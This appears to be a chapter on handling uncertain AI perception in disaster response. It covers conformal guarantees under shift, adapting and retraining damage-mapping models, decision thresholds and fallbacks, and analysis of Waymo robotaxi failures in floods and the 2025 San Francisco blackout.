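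If the new case is like the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces large sets.

The 90% is an average over all buildings. If 5% of buildings are destroyed, the sets could miss all of them and still meet the target by being right for 94.7% of the rest. Calibrating each class separately fixes this, but requires enough examples of destroyed buildings.

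### Why a new disaster breaks the guarantee

The counting argument assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change the probability of the data. A random sample of houses from one storm satisfies this. If the calibration houses come from past hurricanes and the new one from an earthquake, the new score may tend to rank near the top, and the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

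Nearby buildings share construction, weather and lighting, so their data are correlated. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026) notes that this spatial correlation makes the effective calibration sample smaller than the number of points. Two thousand houses from two hurricanes therefore provide much less information about the next hurricane than two thousand independent examples would.

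A system can test the assumption of exchangeability while it works. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes a running score that behaves like the money of someone betting against exchangeability. If the assumption holds, the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value, so reaching that level is good evidence of a change. However, a test based on prediction errors needs the correct labels to arrive during the disaster response.

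### Treating whole disasters as the cases

A more realistic assumption is that the disasters are exchangeable, even though their buildings aren't. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) developed hierarchical conformal prediction for this kind of grouped data. With K past disasters for calibration, each gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), shared equally among its buildings. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to the new disaster, whose scores are still unknown, so the method places that weight at an infinitely bad score.

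For a 90% guarantee, the finite scores must hold at least 90% of the weight:

K/(K + 1) ≥ 0.9, so K ≥ 9.

With eight past disasters, they hold only 88.9% of the weight, so the threshold is infinite and every building gets every possible label. With nine, the threshold is the worst score of any building in those disasters, so the label sets will probably still be very large. With 19, the threshold falls to the 94.7th percentile of the weighted past scores.

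These disasters must be separate from the ones used for training. CLARKE's dataset covers ten disasters, so setting nine aside would leave one for training. xBD, the satellite dataset behind the xView2 challenge, covers 19 and would leave ten. The new disaster must also plausibly be the same kind of event as the past ones. Since CLARKE's ten include no earthquakes, they can't support a guarantee for an earthquake.

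Even a valid guarantee of this kind is an average across disasters. The sets could be right for every building in nine disasters and wrong for every building in the tenth. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger guarantee that, with 90% probability, the sets will be right for at least 90% of the buildings in the new disaster. For each past disaster, the method finds the threshold that makes the sets right for 90% of the buildings, then uses a high-ranking value from that list. It again needs at least nine past disasters, and with exactly nine it has to use the largest threshold.

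The first labels from the new scene can make the sets more useful. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) uses half of these labels to adapt the model's predictions and the other half, together with past groups, for calibration. The labelled buildings must be a random sample, so a team can't label only the street it reaches first. Mallick and colleagues tested the method on simulations and income data, not on disasters.

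### Weighted and adaptive thresholds

Weighted conformal prediction gives more influence to calibration cases that resemble the new scene. The weight is

w(x) = probability of x at the new scene / probability of x in the calibration data.

Suppose 80% of the calibration buildings have pitched roofs and 20% have flat ones, and the new city has the reverse. Pitched-roof cases then get a weight of 0.25 and flat-roof cases a weight of 4. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that this weighting handles covariate shift but not concept shift. The method also needs accurate weights, and no weight can make up for a roof type missing from the calibration data.

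Adaptive conformal inference changes the error setting after each result:

new setting = old setting + γ × (target − miss),

where a miss counts as 1, a success as 0, and γ is the step size. With a 10% target and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers the setting by 0.045, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the long-run error rate settles at 10%.

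The adaptive method needs no assumption about how the data change, but someone must supply the correct answer after each prediction, and the guarantee holds only over the long run. Burning Cost (2026) warns that a sudden jump in insurance claims could make the intervals useless for three months, which would be too long for a search for survivors that lasts days. In the COVID-19 study, the method regained its target coverage under severe shift, but its prediction sets became much less informative.

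### A guarantee that floods the whole map

In *Conformal Risk Control for Sentinel-1 Flood Maps under Event Shift*, Nisfer, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) tested how useful a conformal threshold is on ten floods, leaving each out of training in turn. The software marked a pixel as flooded if its flood probability reached the threshold, which the team chose to keep the average share of missed water at or below 10%. The labels included permanent water such as rivers.

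For eight floods, the only threshold that met the target on the calibration images was zero, so the software marked every valid pixel as flooded. These maps covered 4 to 22 times the true area of water. For the other two floods, in Somalia and Nigeria, the threshold was just above zero and the maps missed 17% and 20% of the water. The model's predictions were often reasonable before the conformal threshold was applied. In the Mekong test, the overlap with the true water (IoU) was 0.86 at the usual threshold of 0.5 but 0.24 at the conformal threshold.

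Recalibrating the threshold with labelled image tiles from the new flood rarely fixed this. The team tried 10, 20 and 50 tiles, repeating each test with 30 different samples. Under 1% of attempts with 10 tiles met the target with a threshold above zero, compared with 8% of attempts with 20 tiles, although the two figures cover different sets of floods. With 50 tiles, recalibration worked in 24 of 30 attempts in Paraguay and in none in India or the United States.

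Part of the reason is that the formula adds a safety margin for small samples. The average loss on n calibration tiles may be at most

0.10 − 0.90/n,

which is 1% for 10 tiles, 5.5% for 20 and 8.2% for 50. The other reason is that recalibration moves only the threshold. If the model gives some water a lower score than dry land, no threshold can separate them.

### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation changes the model itself, using only the unlabelled images that arrive during the response. The usual method, entropy minimisation, has three steps:

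1. The model predicts labels for a batch of new images.
2. The software calculates the entropy of each prediction.
3. It adjusts a small set of parameters, often those that rescale the network's internal signals, to reduce the entropy, then moves on to the next batch.

The reasoning behind this, given in *WISE-ATTA* (2026), is that many shifts lower a model's confidence without changing its top-ranked label. Making predictions more confident may therefore restore some accuracy on slightly hazy images.

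But entropy doesn't depend on the correct label. A prediction with 99% confidence has an entropy of 0.08 bits whether it is right or wrong. The easiest way for the model to lower entropy across all images may be to label every house intact, a failure known as collapse. Its confidence would then be higher than ever, so someone checking that confidence would think the model had improved.

*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) lists three conditions that make adaptation risky: a mixture of shifts, very small batches, and label proportions that change over time. A drone can easily meet all three on one flight if it passes through smoke and then glare, sends a few images at a time, and crosses an intact suburb before reaching a destroyed one. Severe shift also makes adaptation risky. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) found that, in medical images, severe shift merged the feature clusters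 of different classes. This biased the model's predictions, which adaptation then reinforced.

Developers can safeguard adaptation by excluding images with high entropy, resetting the model to its original state at fixed intervals, or stopping when its internal statistics move too far from the original ones. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes examples of each. *WISE-ATTA* instead uses a limited number of human labels during adaptation. The evidence for damage mapping is discouraging so far. On BRIGHT, the best of five standard methods for using unlabelled images from a new disaster gained less than one percentage point.

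### Learning from responders' corrections

Labels from the new event have worked much better. *AI for Disaster Rapid Damage Assessment from Microblogs* describes a system that Imran, Qazi and colleagues ran during Hurricane Dorian in 2019. It collected 279,819 images from Twitter, removed duplicates and irrelevant pictures, and graded the damage in the rest. Over 42 hours, 28 trained emergency volunteers in Maryland checked samples of its output and corrected the mistakes.

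Their 28,050 usable labels showed that the model had transferred badly, since only 26% of the images it flagged as damaged showed damage. When the researchers added 19,635 of these labels to the original training data and also varied the training images artificially, macro F1 on other Dorian images rose from 0.570 to 0.718. The same artificial variation without the new labels lowered it to 0.547. The retraining was a later experiment, so it did not help during the hurricane.

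Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab included local training in its response to the February 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. The lab mapped damage in four cities from images taken in the first three days and estimated that 3,800 buildings were damaged. A later study compared the map with the known condition of health facilities. The map correctly classified 94% of the undamaged facilities but only 43% of the damaged ones, so responders could not assume that an unflagged facility was safe. One reason for the missed damage was that the software ignored rubble outside a building's outline.

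A month later, the lab worked with the American Red Cross after a tornado hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi. Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid building damage assessment workflow*, labeled 153 examples on one satellite image: 48 damaged buildings, 71 undamaged ones and 34 patches of background. They fine-tuned a small network on these examples and used it to assess damage to 1,347 buildings. The workflow took less than two hours per image, and the Red Cross had the results two days after the tornado.

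The map had 96% precision and 74% recall when the researchers checked it only against their own reading of the satellite image. Red Cross surveys at 830 matched addresses later gave 86% precision and 80% recall. Checking against the image alone can therefore understate false alarms.

### HASTE in 2025 and 2026

*HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes the web platform that grew out of this work. The platform needs no programming and offers two methods. In the first, an analyst outlines examples and the software trains a new network for that scene, which takes one to two hours per round. To reduce false alarms with little extra effort, the analyst can also outline a large undamaged area, and training then penalises any damage predicted there.

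In the second method, a pretrained encoder turns each building into a list of features. The analyst clicks on a few damaged and intact buildings, and a simple classifier grades the rest in seconds. On xBD, the best encoders reached an AUROC of 0.84 for telling damaged buildings from intact ones with 1% of the labels, or a few dozen buildings per disaster. With 10%, they reached 0.91, compared with 0.88 for a conventional network trained on all the labels. HASTE's default encoder is faster but less accurate, scoring 0.70 with 1% of the labels and 0.80 with 10%, so another encoder is a better choice when labels are few.

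The lab used the first method for the recent responses below. The damage totals for Jamaica and Madagascar are estimates based on the map's count, corrected for the errors found in a checked sample.

| Response | Recall | Precision | Damaged buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Melissa, Black River, Jamaica, October 2025 | 96% | 82% | 31,000 |
| Hurricane Melissa, Montego Bay, Jamaica | 86% | 71% | 18,000 |
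| Cyclone Gezani, Toamasina, Madagascar, February 2026 | 97% | 79% | 23,000 |
| Toamasina again, smaller area, March 2026 | 83% | 87% | 13,000 |
| Earthquakes, La Guaira coast, Venezuela, June 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | 8,400 flagged |

Here too, analysts judged the samples from the images, so damage invisible from above doesn't count as a miss. In Black River, cloud hid 65,000 of 110,000 buildings, which had a larger effect than the model's errors. If damage was equally common under the cloud, a recall of 96% on the visible buildings means the map showed only about 39% of all damaged buildings. HASTE marks hidden buildings as unknown instead of intact, so coordinators can see where they need radar, a drone or a ground team.

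Results still need to be compared after local training. In Toamasina, the software graded many buildings as damaged in February and undamaged in March. Robinson and colleagues can't tell how much of this change was repair and how much was model error. In Venezuela, when overlapping satellite images gave conflicting results for a building, the lab recorded the conflict as a warning on that building.

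### Keep, recalibrate, retrain or withdraw

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) explains that deciding when to retrain is hard because there are few examples, nobody knows how much the data have shifted, and the costs of retraining are difficult to compare with those of poor performance. Checking a random sample of local buildings is the best starting point. The Rolling Fork team checked 250, which would take one person about 40 minutes at ten seconds each.

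A sample of 250 labeled buildings is too small to check a model if damage is rare. If 2% of buildings are damaged, the sample will contain about five of them. A model that finds four of those five could have a true recall anywhere from 28% to 99%, so the team would need to label more buildings, especially in areas where reports suggest damage. The team must also keep the labels used for checking separate from those used for recalibration or training, or the model will seem to perform better than it does.

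The sample shows whether a new threshold could be enough. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) tested an xBD-trained model on images of the Turkish earthquake. The model's F1 scores, out of 100, were 84 for locating buildings and 0.02 for grading their damage. The building outlines were still useful, but the damage grading needed to be retrained or withdrawn.

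| Choice | When it fits | Labels needed | Time once images arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | It passes on a random local sample, including enough damaged buildings | About 250 for checking, more if damage is rare | About 40 minutes |
| Recalibrate | It ranks buildings well, but its probabilities or threshold are wrong | At least 9 for a conformal threshold with a 10% target, and realistically 100 or more, plus the checking sample | Up to an hour of labelling, then seconds of computing |
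| Retrain on local labels | It confuses damaged and intact buildings, but a person can tell them apart in the images | A few dozen buildings for a simple classifier or about 150 outlined examples for a new network, plus the checking sample | Seconds per update for the classifier, one to two hours per round for the network |
| Withdraw it | The images can't show the damage, or the retrained model still fails | None if the images are unusable, otherwise the checking sample | Immediately |

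The people who run the model will probably have to raise the question themselves. When Manzini and colleagues trained 91 disaster practitioners to use CLARKE, the practitioners asked only one question about how the model had performed in evaluation.

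## Deciding what to do when perception is doubtful

Suppose an AI system estimates from a drone image that a road has a 5% chance of being too deeply flooded for an ambulance. Even if that estimate is well calibrated, whether the driver should turn back also depends on how much harm a needless detour would do and how much worse it would be to drive into deep water.

### When a risk is high enough to act on

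Let p be the chance of the hazard, C the cost of a needless precaution and M the cost of a missed hazard. A precaution that turns out to be necessary counts as zero, and M is the extra loss from not taking it. The expected costs are then:

- (1 − p) × C for taking the precaution, which is wasted only if there is no hazard
- p × M for continuing

The precaution is the better choice when p × M > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

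p > C / (C + M).

If driving into deep water is 99 times as bad as a needless detour, the ambulance should turn back when the chance of deep water is above 1%. It should turn back at 5%, even though 19 out of 20 such roads would be passable. The threshold depends only on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other. A system that reports only the more likely label acts as if both mistakes were equally bad, which puts the threshold at 50%.

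A low threshold works only if the model estimates small probabilities accurately. Suppose a model assigns a 0.5% chance of being impassable to roads that are actually impassable 3% of the time. The ambulance would continue, with an expected loss of 0.03 × 99 = 2.97, when turning back would have an expected loss of 0.97. Developers could easily miss this error, because about a fifth of tests on 100 such roads would find at most one impassable road.

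The same rule applies to sending a search team. If coordinators consider missing a survivor 49 times as bad as a wasted visit, the threshold is 2%. In the earlier example of a drone search, 0.9% of the flagged image tiles contained a person, too few to justify visiting each one. After a thermal check, the figure was 15%, well above the threshold. But the rule assumes that a team is free. With ten teams and hundreds of flagged tiles, each visit delays another, so coordinators have to rank the tiles.

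### Looking again before deciding

Gathering more information is often a third choice. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model for choosing actions when the true state is hidden. It specifies the possible states, the actions and their penalties, how the state can change, and how likely each sensor reading is in each state. The software assigns a probability to each state and updates these probabilities, together called a belief, after every reading.

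Take a flooded road with two states, passable and impassable, and the costs used above. The vehicle can cross, turn back or measure the depth. Each measurement costs 0.1 and gives the right reading, "deep" or "shallow", 90% of the time. If b is the current chance that the road is impassable, the lowest achievable expected cost V(b) is the smallest of three numbers:

- 99b for crossing
- 1 − b for turning back
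- 0.1 + P(deep) × V(b after "deep") + P(shallow) × V(b after "shallow") for measuring

If b starts at 5%, the probability of a shallow reading is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86. By Bayes' rule, that reading lowers b to 0.005/0.86, or 0.58%, which is below the 1% threshold, so the vehicle can cross. A deep reading raises b to 32%, so the vehicle should turn back. The table compares plans with at most two measurements.

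| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Cross at once | 4.95 |
| Turn back at once | 0.95 |
| Measure once and cross if the reading is shallow | 0.69 |
| Measure again after a shallow reading and cross only if both are shallow | 0.42 |

A second measurement is worth taking even though the first already justified crossing, because a mistaken crossing would do so much harm. This assumes the two readings have independent errors. If a reflection on the water produced the same wrong reading twice, the second measurement would add no information.

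The state can also change during the measurement. Suppose a passable road has a 2% chance of flooding in that time. After a shallow reading, b is then 0.0058 + 0.9942 × 0.02, or 2.6%. The vehicle should still turn back at that probability, so a slow measurement can be worthless however accurate it is.

A belief also keeps information from earlier sensor readings. If a passing truck hides a police officer for two seconds, the belief should still include the officer. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reported that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued a recall after a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view.

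### A car that detected the flood and drove on

Robotaxis have to make these decisions in floods and blackouts, though they aren't rescue vehicles, and US law requires their makers to report safety defects. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that floodwater swept an empty Waymo car, apparently the same one, into a creek in San Antonio that month.

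The car had already detected the danger, so a better flood detector alone would not have solved the problem. Slowing down reduces the force of a collision but doesn't change the depth of the water. If slowing cut the loss in the example from 99 to 90, the threshold for stopping would rise only from 1% to 1.1%. The filing doesn't explain why the software had the car continue.

Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its driverless systems. On the day of the incident, it applied an interim remedy that narrowed the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. These measures reduce the number of floods a car encounters but don't change how it responds to them. The regulator, NHTSA, told Waymo in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software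 May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), to file an amended report describing the final remedy. It is unclear whether Waymo has done so.

The interim remedy failed within a month. On 20 May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a flash-flood alert, and another empty Waymo car got stuck. Waymo told AJC (2026) that it uses such alerts as only one of several inputs for monitoring the weather. It did not answer a question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main, which no weather service would forecast.

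Rachael Knudsen, an AJC videographer riding in a different car that day, described getting stuck three times. The car first tried to pull over for safety into a flooded car park. It later drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the lane with deeper water while other cars got through in the lane beside it. The 20-minute trip took two and a half hours.

Waymo then paused its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio had already been paused since late April. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told TTNews that pausing was the responsible choice in the short term, but that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather. Disaster-response machines need that ability even more, because they can't wait for the weather to clear.

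On 18 November 2026, Waymo cars in San Francisco had the opposite problem. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Another passenger reported that their car pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half and that they couldn't reach support. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it suspended the service at about 11 a.m. By then, cars were already stuck on flooded streets.

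### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns. In some cases, the software also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it's safe to go, and the car waits for the answer.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But their requests for confirmation came so close together that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

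Waymo (2026) later told California's utilities regulator that some signals were out by noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. It said it began sending cars back to their depots at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual level, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The county transportation authority's account, SFCTA (2026), refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to be the number of stops. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo says some stops were due to ordinary congestion, so dividing the stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate for dark signals.

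Such a rate would also leave out the worst effects. According to SFCTA, stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. The city's dispatchers called that line 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

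Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, considered the failure "entirely foreseeable". The evidence favours Koopman, because Waymo had anticipated that signals could fail, and a citywide blackout was bound to make many cars send requests at about the same time. Waymo's own explanation, that it had not adjusted the precaution to its current scale, also supports his criticism.

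Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that software may also have assigned requests to remote workers badly, making delays longer than the shortage of workers alone would have. Some robotaxis were also blocking each other, so a worker might have had to free one car before answering another's request could help. Smith was speculating shortly after the event, before Waymo had published its account.

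Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The company can also notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars "don't even need to reach out" for help at dark signals, according to a Waymo manager (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This deals with the main cause of the backlog, but it also removes a human check at the intersections where the software would have asked for one. The safety of the change therefore depends on how often the software is wrong at those intersections.

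### How a backlog grows

A small invented example shows how quickly a backlog can build up. Operators clear 40 requests a minute, but 60 arrive. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so after 30 minutes 600 requests are waiting. A new request then has to wait for those 600 to clear, which takes 600/40 = 15 minutes. In general, if a requests arrive and c are cleared each minute, then after t minutes:

queue = (a − c) × t, and waiting time = (a − c) × t / c.

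The backlog also outlasts the surge. If arrivals fall to 30 a minute after half an hour, the queue shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes another hour to clear. By the time an operator sees a request that is 15 minutes old, the scene in front of the car may have changed.

A real fleet's queue can't grow without limit, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. In a fleet of 829 cars, 600 waiting requests would mean that nearly three-quarters of the cars had stopped. The queue would then level off only because so few cars were still moving.

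Halving the number of requests, for example by telling all the cars about the blackout, would cut them to 30 a minute and prevent the queue. Hiring 50% more operators would only just keep up with the original 60 a minute.

The third way is to answer the most urgent requests first. Suppose 3 of the 60 requests each minute come from cars that are blocking an ambulance or fire engine. Operators who take these first can answer them almost at once and still have capacity for 37 of the other 57 requests a minute. After half an hour, a new ordinary request waits about 16 minutes (600/37) instead of 15. Urgent cases can be hard to recognise, since a stationary car may not detect an ambulance stuck several vehicles behind it. Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that it was creating a triage system of this kind for operational problems.

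Whether to ask an operator depends on the wait. On the flooded road with a 5% chance of being impassable, turning back has an expected loss of 0.95. An operator who always gives the right answer would reduce that to zero. If each minute of waiting adds a loss of 0.1, asking is worthwhile when the wait is shorter than 9.5 minutes. If the wait is 15 minutes, the car should turn back at once, so the software needs the current waiting time before it decides whether to ask.

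### Choosing a fallback

A fallback is what a system does when it can't safely carry on as planned. None is safe everywhere.

| Fallback | Works well when | Becomes a hazard when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The danger is ahead and there is room to wait | The vehicle blocks a lane, or the danger is approaching it |
| Retreat | The way back is known to be clear | The route has changed, or the refuge is unsafe too |
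| Slow down | Harm increases with speed, or the view improves closer up | The harm doesn't depend on speed, as in deep water |
| Continue | Stopping would probably do more harm | The system underestimates the danger ahead |
| Ask a person | Questions are rare and the person can see enough to answer | Many machines ask at once, or the connection fails |

Under the threshold rule, stopping is sometimes the wrong choice. Suppose a car is in an intersection with an ambulance behind it, and the loss from continuing into a real hazard is still 99. Stopping would block the ambulance, a loss of 20 whether or not the hazard is real. Stopping is then better only if p × 99 is more than 20, so p must be above about 20%. At 5%, the expected loss from continuing is 4.95, so the car should clear the intersection. If it could pull into a side street with a loss of 2, that would be better still.

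Whether stopping is the better choice depends on whose interests are counted. Michele Riva left a stationary Waymo car during the blackout and walked home. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that Riva acknowledged the stop was unpleasant for other drivers but thought it better to be safe than sorry. That is reasonable for a passenger two blocks from home, but the same stop was far worse for the patient in the delayed ambulance. Fortune (2025) reports that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

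Waiting also uses energy. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that idling cars ran out of charge in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours. A drone that hovers while waiting for instructions has a stricter limit because it must keep enough charge to land safely. A ground robot that stops in a narrow void may block the only way in for rescuers.

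An automated vehicle is in what engineers call a minimal risk condition when it has reduced the risk as far as it can. Smith argues that the definition needs a lower limit, so that simply pausing in a live traffic lane, which a human driver would not do, doesn't qualify. Under the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while a level 3 system can rely on a person to take over. On Smith's view, a car that just waits in the lane for remote help would arguably be level 3.

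Correcting one kind of error can make another more likely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), apparently the filing on Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, describes an update that stopped the software from prioritizing staying out of other vehicles' way. This makes the cars more willing to stay put, which is correct behind a stopped school bus but could block a fire engine. A single caution setting can't handle both situations, so the software has to account for which vehicles are nearby. The update may not have solved the original problem either. According to Claims Journal, most of the school-bus violations that NHTSA is now investigating happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

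Slowing down and asking for help have also had mixed results. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo's response after its cars drove into motorway construction zones. Waymo made the software slow a car down when it might be in such a zone, and gave remote workers more ability to help. Its cars began returning to motorways on 25 June 2026. In November, California barred them from the state's motorways over a series of such incidents, and Waymo issued another recall because cars could enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events but was still working on the remedy.

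A vehicle should choose a fallback before it needs one. A car that checks for space beyond an intersection before entering won't have to stop in the middle. If it requests help a minute before reaching a traffic light that is out, the first minute of waiting doesn't delay it.

### Human oversight as a limited resource

Human review is a common safeguard for uncertain AI, but it works only if the reviewer has the time and information to check properly. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote workers answer requests from the software, which can accept or reject their advice. The workers don't drive the cars or watch them continuously, so they are unlikely to catch an error that the software makes confidently, because such an error is unlikely to trigger a request.

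In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars send them requests for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies the office questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose this.

Suppose, using invented rates, that each of the 3,000 cars sends one request an hour and each answer takes a worker 30 seconds. On average, 25 workers are busy, so 70 are plenty. If a blackout makes 829 of the cars send a request every three minutes, those cars alone need about 138 workers. A staffing level based on ordinary days can therefore be far too low in an emergency, when one event affects many cars at once.

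For this kind of advice, the connection delay matters much less than a queue of several minutes. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 0.15 seconds for workers in the United States and 0.25 seconds for those abroad. Markey's office criticises the longer delay, which could matter if the scene is changing quickly.

Human answers can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of an incident in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Waymo had told the senator that its software can reject such suggestions, but in this case it did not, so the software and the worker did not act as two independent safeguards. One incident can't show how often this happens.

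People can rely too much on software. Suppose an operator receives 200 requests to proceed in a shift, and 198 of them are safe. An operator who approves everything is right 99% of the time but misses both dangerous cases, and a manager who looks only at the share of correct answers would see excellent performance. A better check is to mix in recorded cases with a known danger and count how many the operator stops.

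Heavy workloads make this problem worse. If 40 operators spend a minute on each request, they clear 40 a minute. To clear 60, they would have to spend only 40 seconds on each, which leaves less time to notice a child or a downed cable. One person supervising a team of rescue robots can be overloaded much sooner, as the burst of gas reports in the Subterranean Challenge showed.

When a company's own staff can't keep up, emergency services have to do the work. Crews retrieved more than 60 Waymo cars during the blackout, and in two cases first responders moved a car themselves. City officials and Waymo agreed that firefighters and police too often end up removing stalled cars. A California law now requires companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. That should shorten calls like the 53-minute one, but a quick answer helps only if the operator can then move the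 car, and San Francisco's fire department said that remote operators sometimes can't.

The city's emergency and fire departments also asked Waymo to connect its software to their notices of areas to avoid, which would keep cars out of a fire scene without anyone having to call. At the March hearing, Waymo's representative could not commit to making that connection.

Making one decision for many cars takes far less human time than answering hundreds of them separately, but it also spreads mistakes. A wrong answer to one car about an intersection affects only that car, but if someone marks a district as having only a power cut when there are also cables in the road, every car there gets the same bad information. Such messages need an expiry time, and cars that find conflicting evidence need a way to report it.

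A disaster that cuts mobile networks may also cut off remote help. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach an operator in time. This works only if there is a safe place to pull over, and the car in Atlanta did not find one. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Cummings and Koopman would also require additional permits once a fleet exceeds a certain size.

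Backup staff would help with a surge but not with a network outage. Koopman also wants proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Smith and fellow law professor Matthew Wansley have called for plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote workers. Wansley and a co-author propose that regulators require companies to take part in simulated emergencies. These exercises should include a period without human help, because the machine must then rely on its built-in fallback.

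## Testing on recorded data

An offline test runs a model on images from past disasters and compares its output with stored labels. The test needs little more than computing time, and nobody gets hurt when the model fails. The score's usefulness to a responder depends mostly on which disasters the images came from and who labeled them.

### Splitting by disaster

A random split can put different streets of the same town in the training and test sets. Splitting by disaster keeps all the data from each event in one set. *Becoming Good at AI for Good* (2021) criticised xBD's official split for including the same disasters in both sets, since the next disaster will probably strike somewhere else.

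Shibli and colleagues measured how well damage can be predicted without images when the data is split at random. Their first predictor scores each tile by the share of its disaster's training tiles that were damaged. Its AUROC, here the chance that a damaged tile scores higher than an undamaged one, was 0.821 on xView2 and 0.715 on BRIGHT. A second predictor used only the hazard type, sensor, image source and pixel size. Its balanced accuracy was 0.725 and 0.600 with a random split, but 0.498 and 0.500 on unseen disasters, no better than guessing.

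*Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 BRIGHT Challenge, which tested the same teams on disasters in the training data and on new ones. Teams had to outline every building and label it intact, damaged or destroyed, using a satellite photograph from before the disaster and a radar image from after it. The first ranking used hidden images from the training disasters, and the final ranking used images from two new disasters, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), averaged over the three classes and over stricter and looser rules for matching outlines.

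| Model | Familiar disasters | Unseen disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Leader of the first ranking | 0.513 | 0.069 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.184 | 0.021 |
| Second-placed team, in its own validation | 0.267 | 0.148 |

The winner scored 0.182 on the unseen disasters, and a buyer who had chosen the leader of the first ranking would have got a much worse system. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of the drop may come from differences in sensor and season, and two disasters are too few for a firm estimate. The winner also adapted its model to the unlabelled test images, which teams had for a week before the deadline, and responders would lack that advantage.

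Testing a model on disasters left out of its training can also show which damage grades it classifies poorly. In *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset*, Gerard, Borne-Pons and Sullivan (2024) retrained the model that won the xView2 competition without any data from the test disasters. Its score fell by about 20% for minor damage and 50% for major damage, but only by a few percentage points for intact and destroyed buildings.

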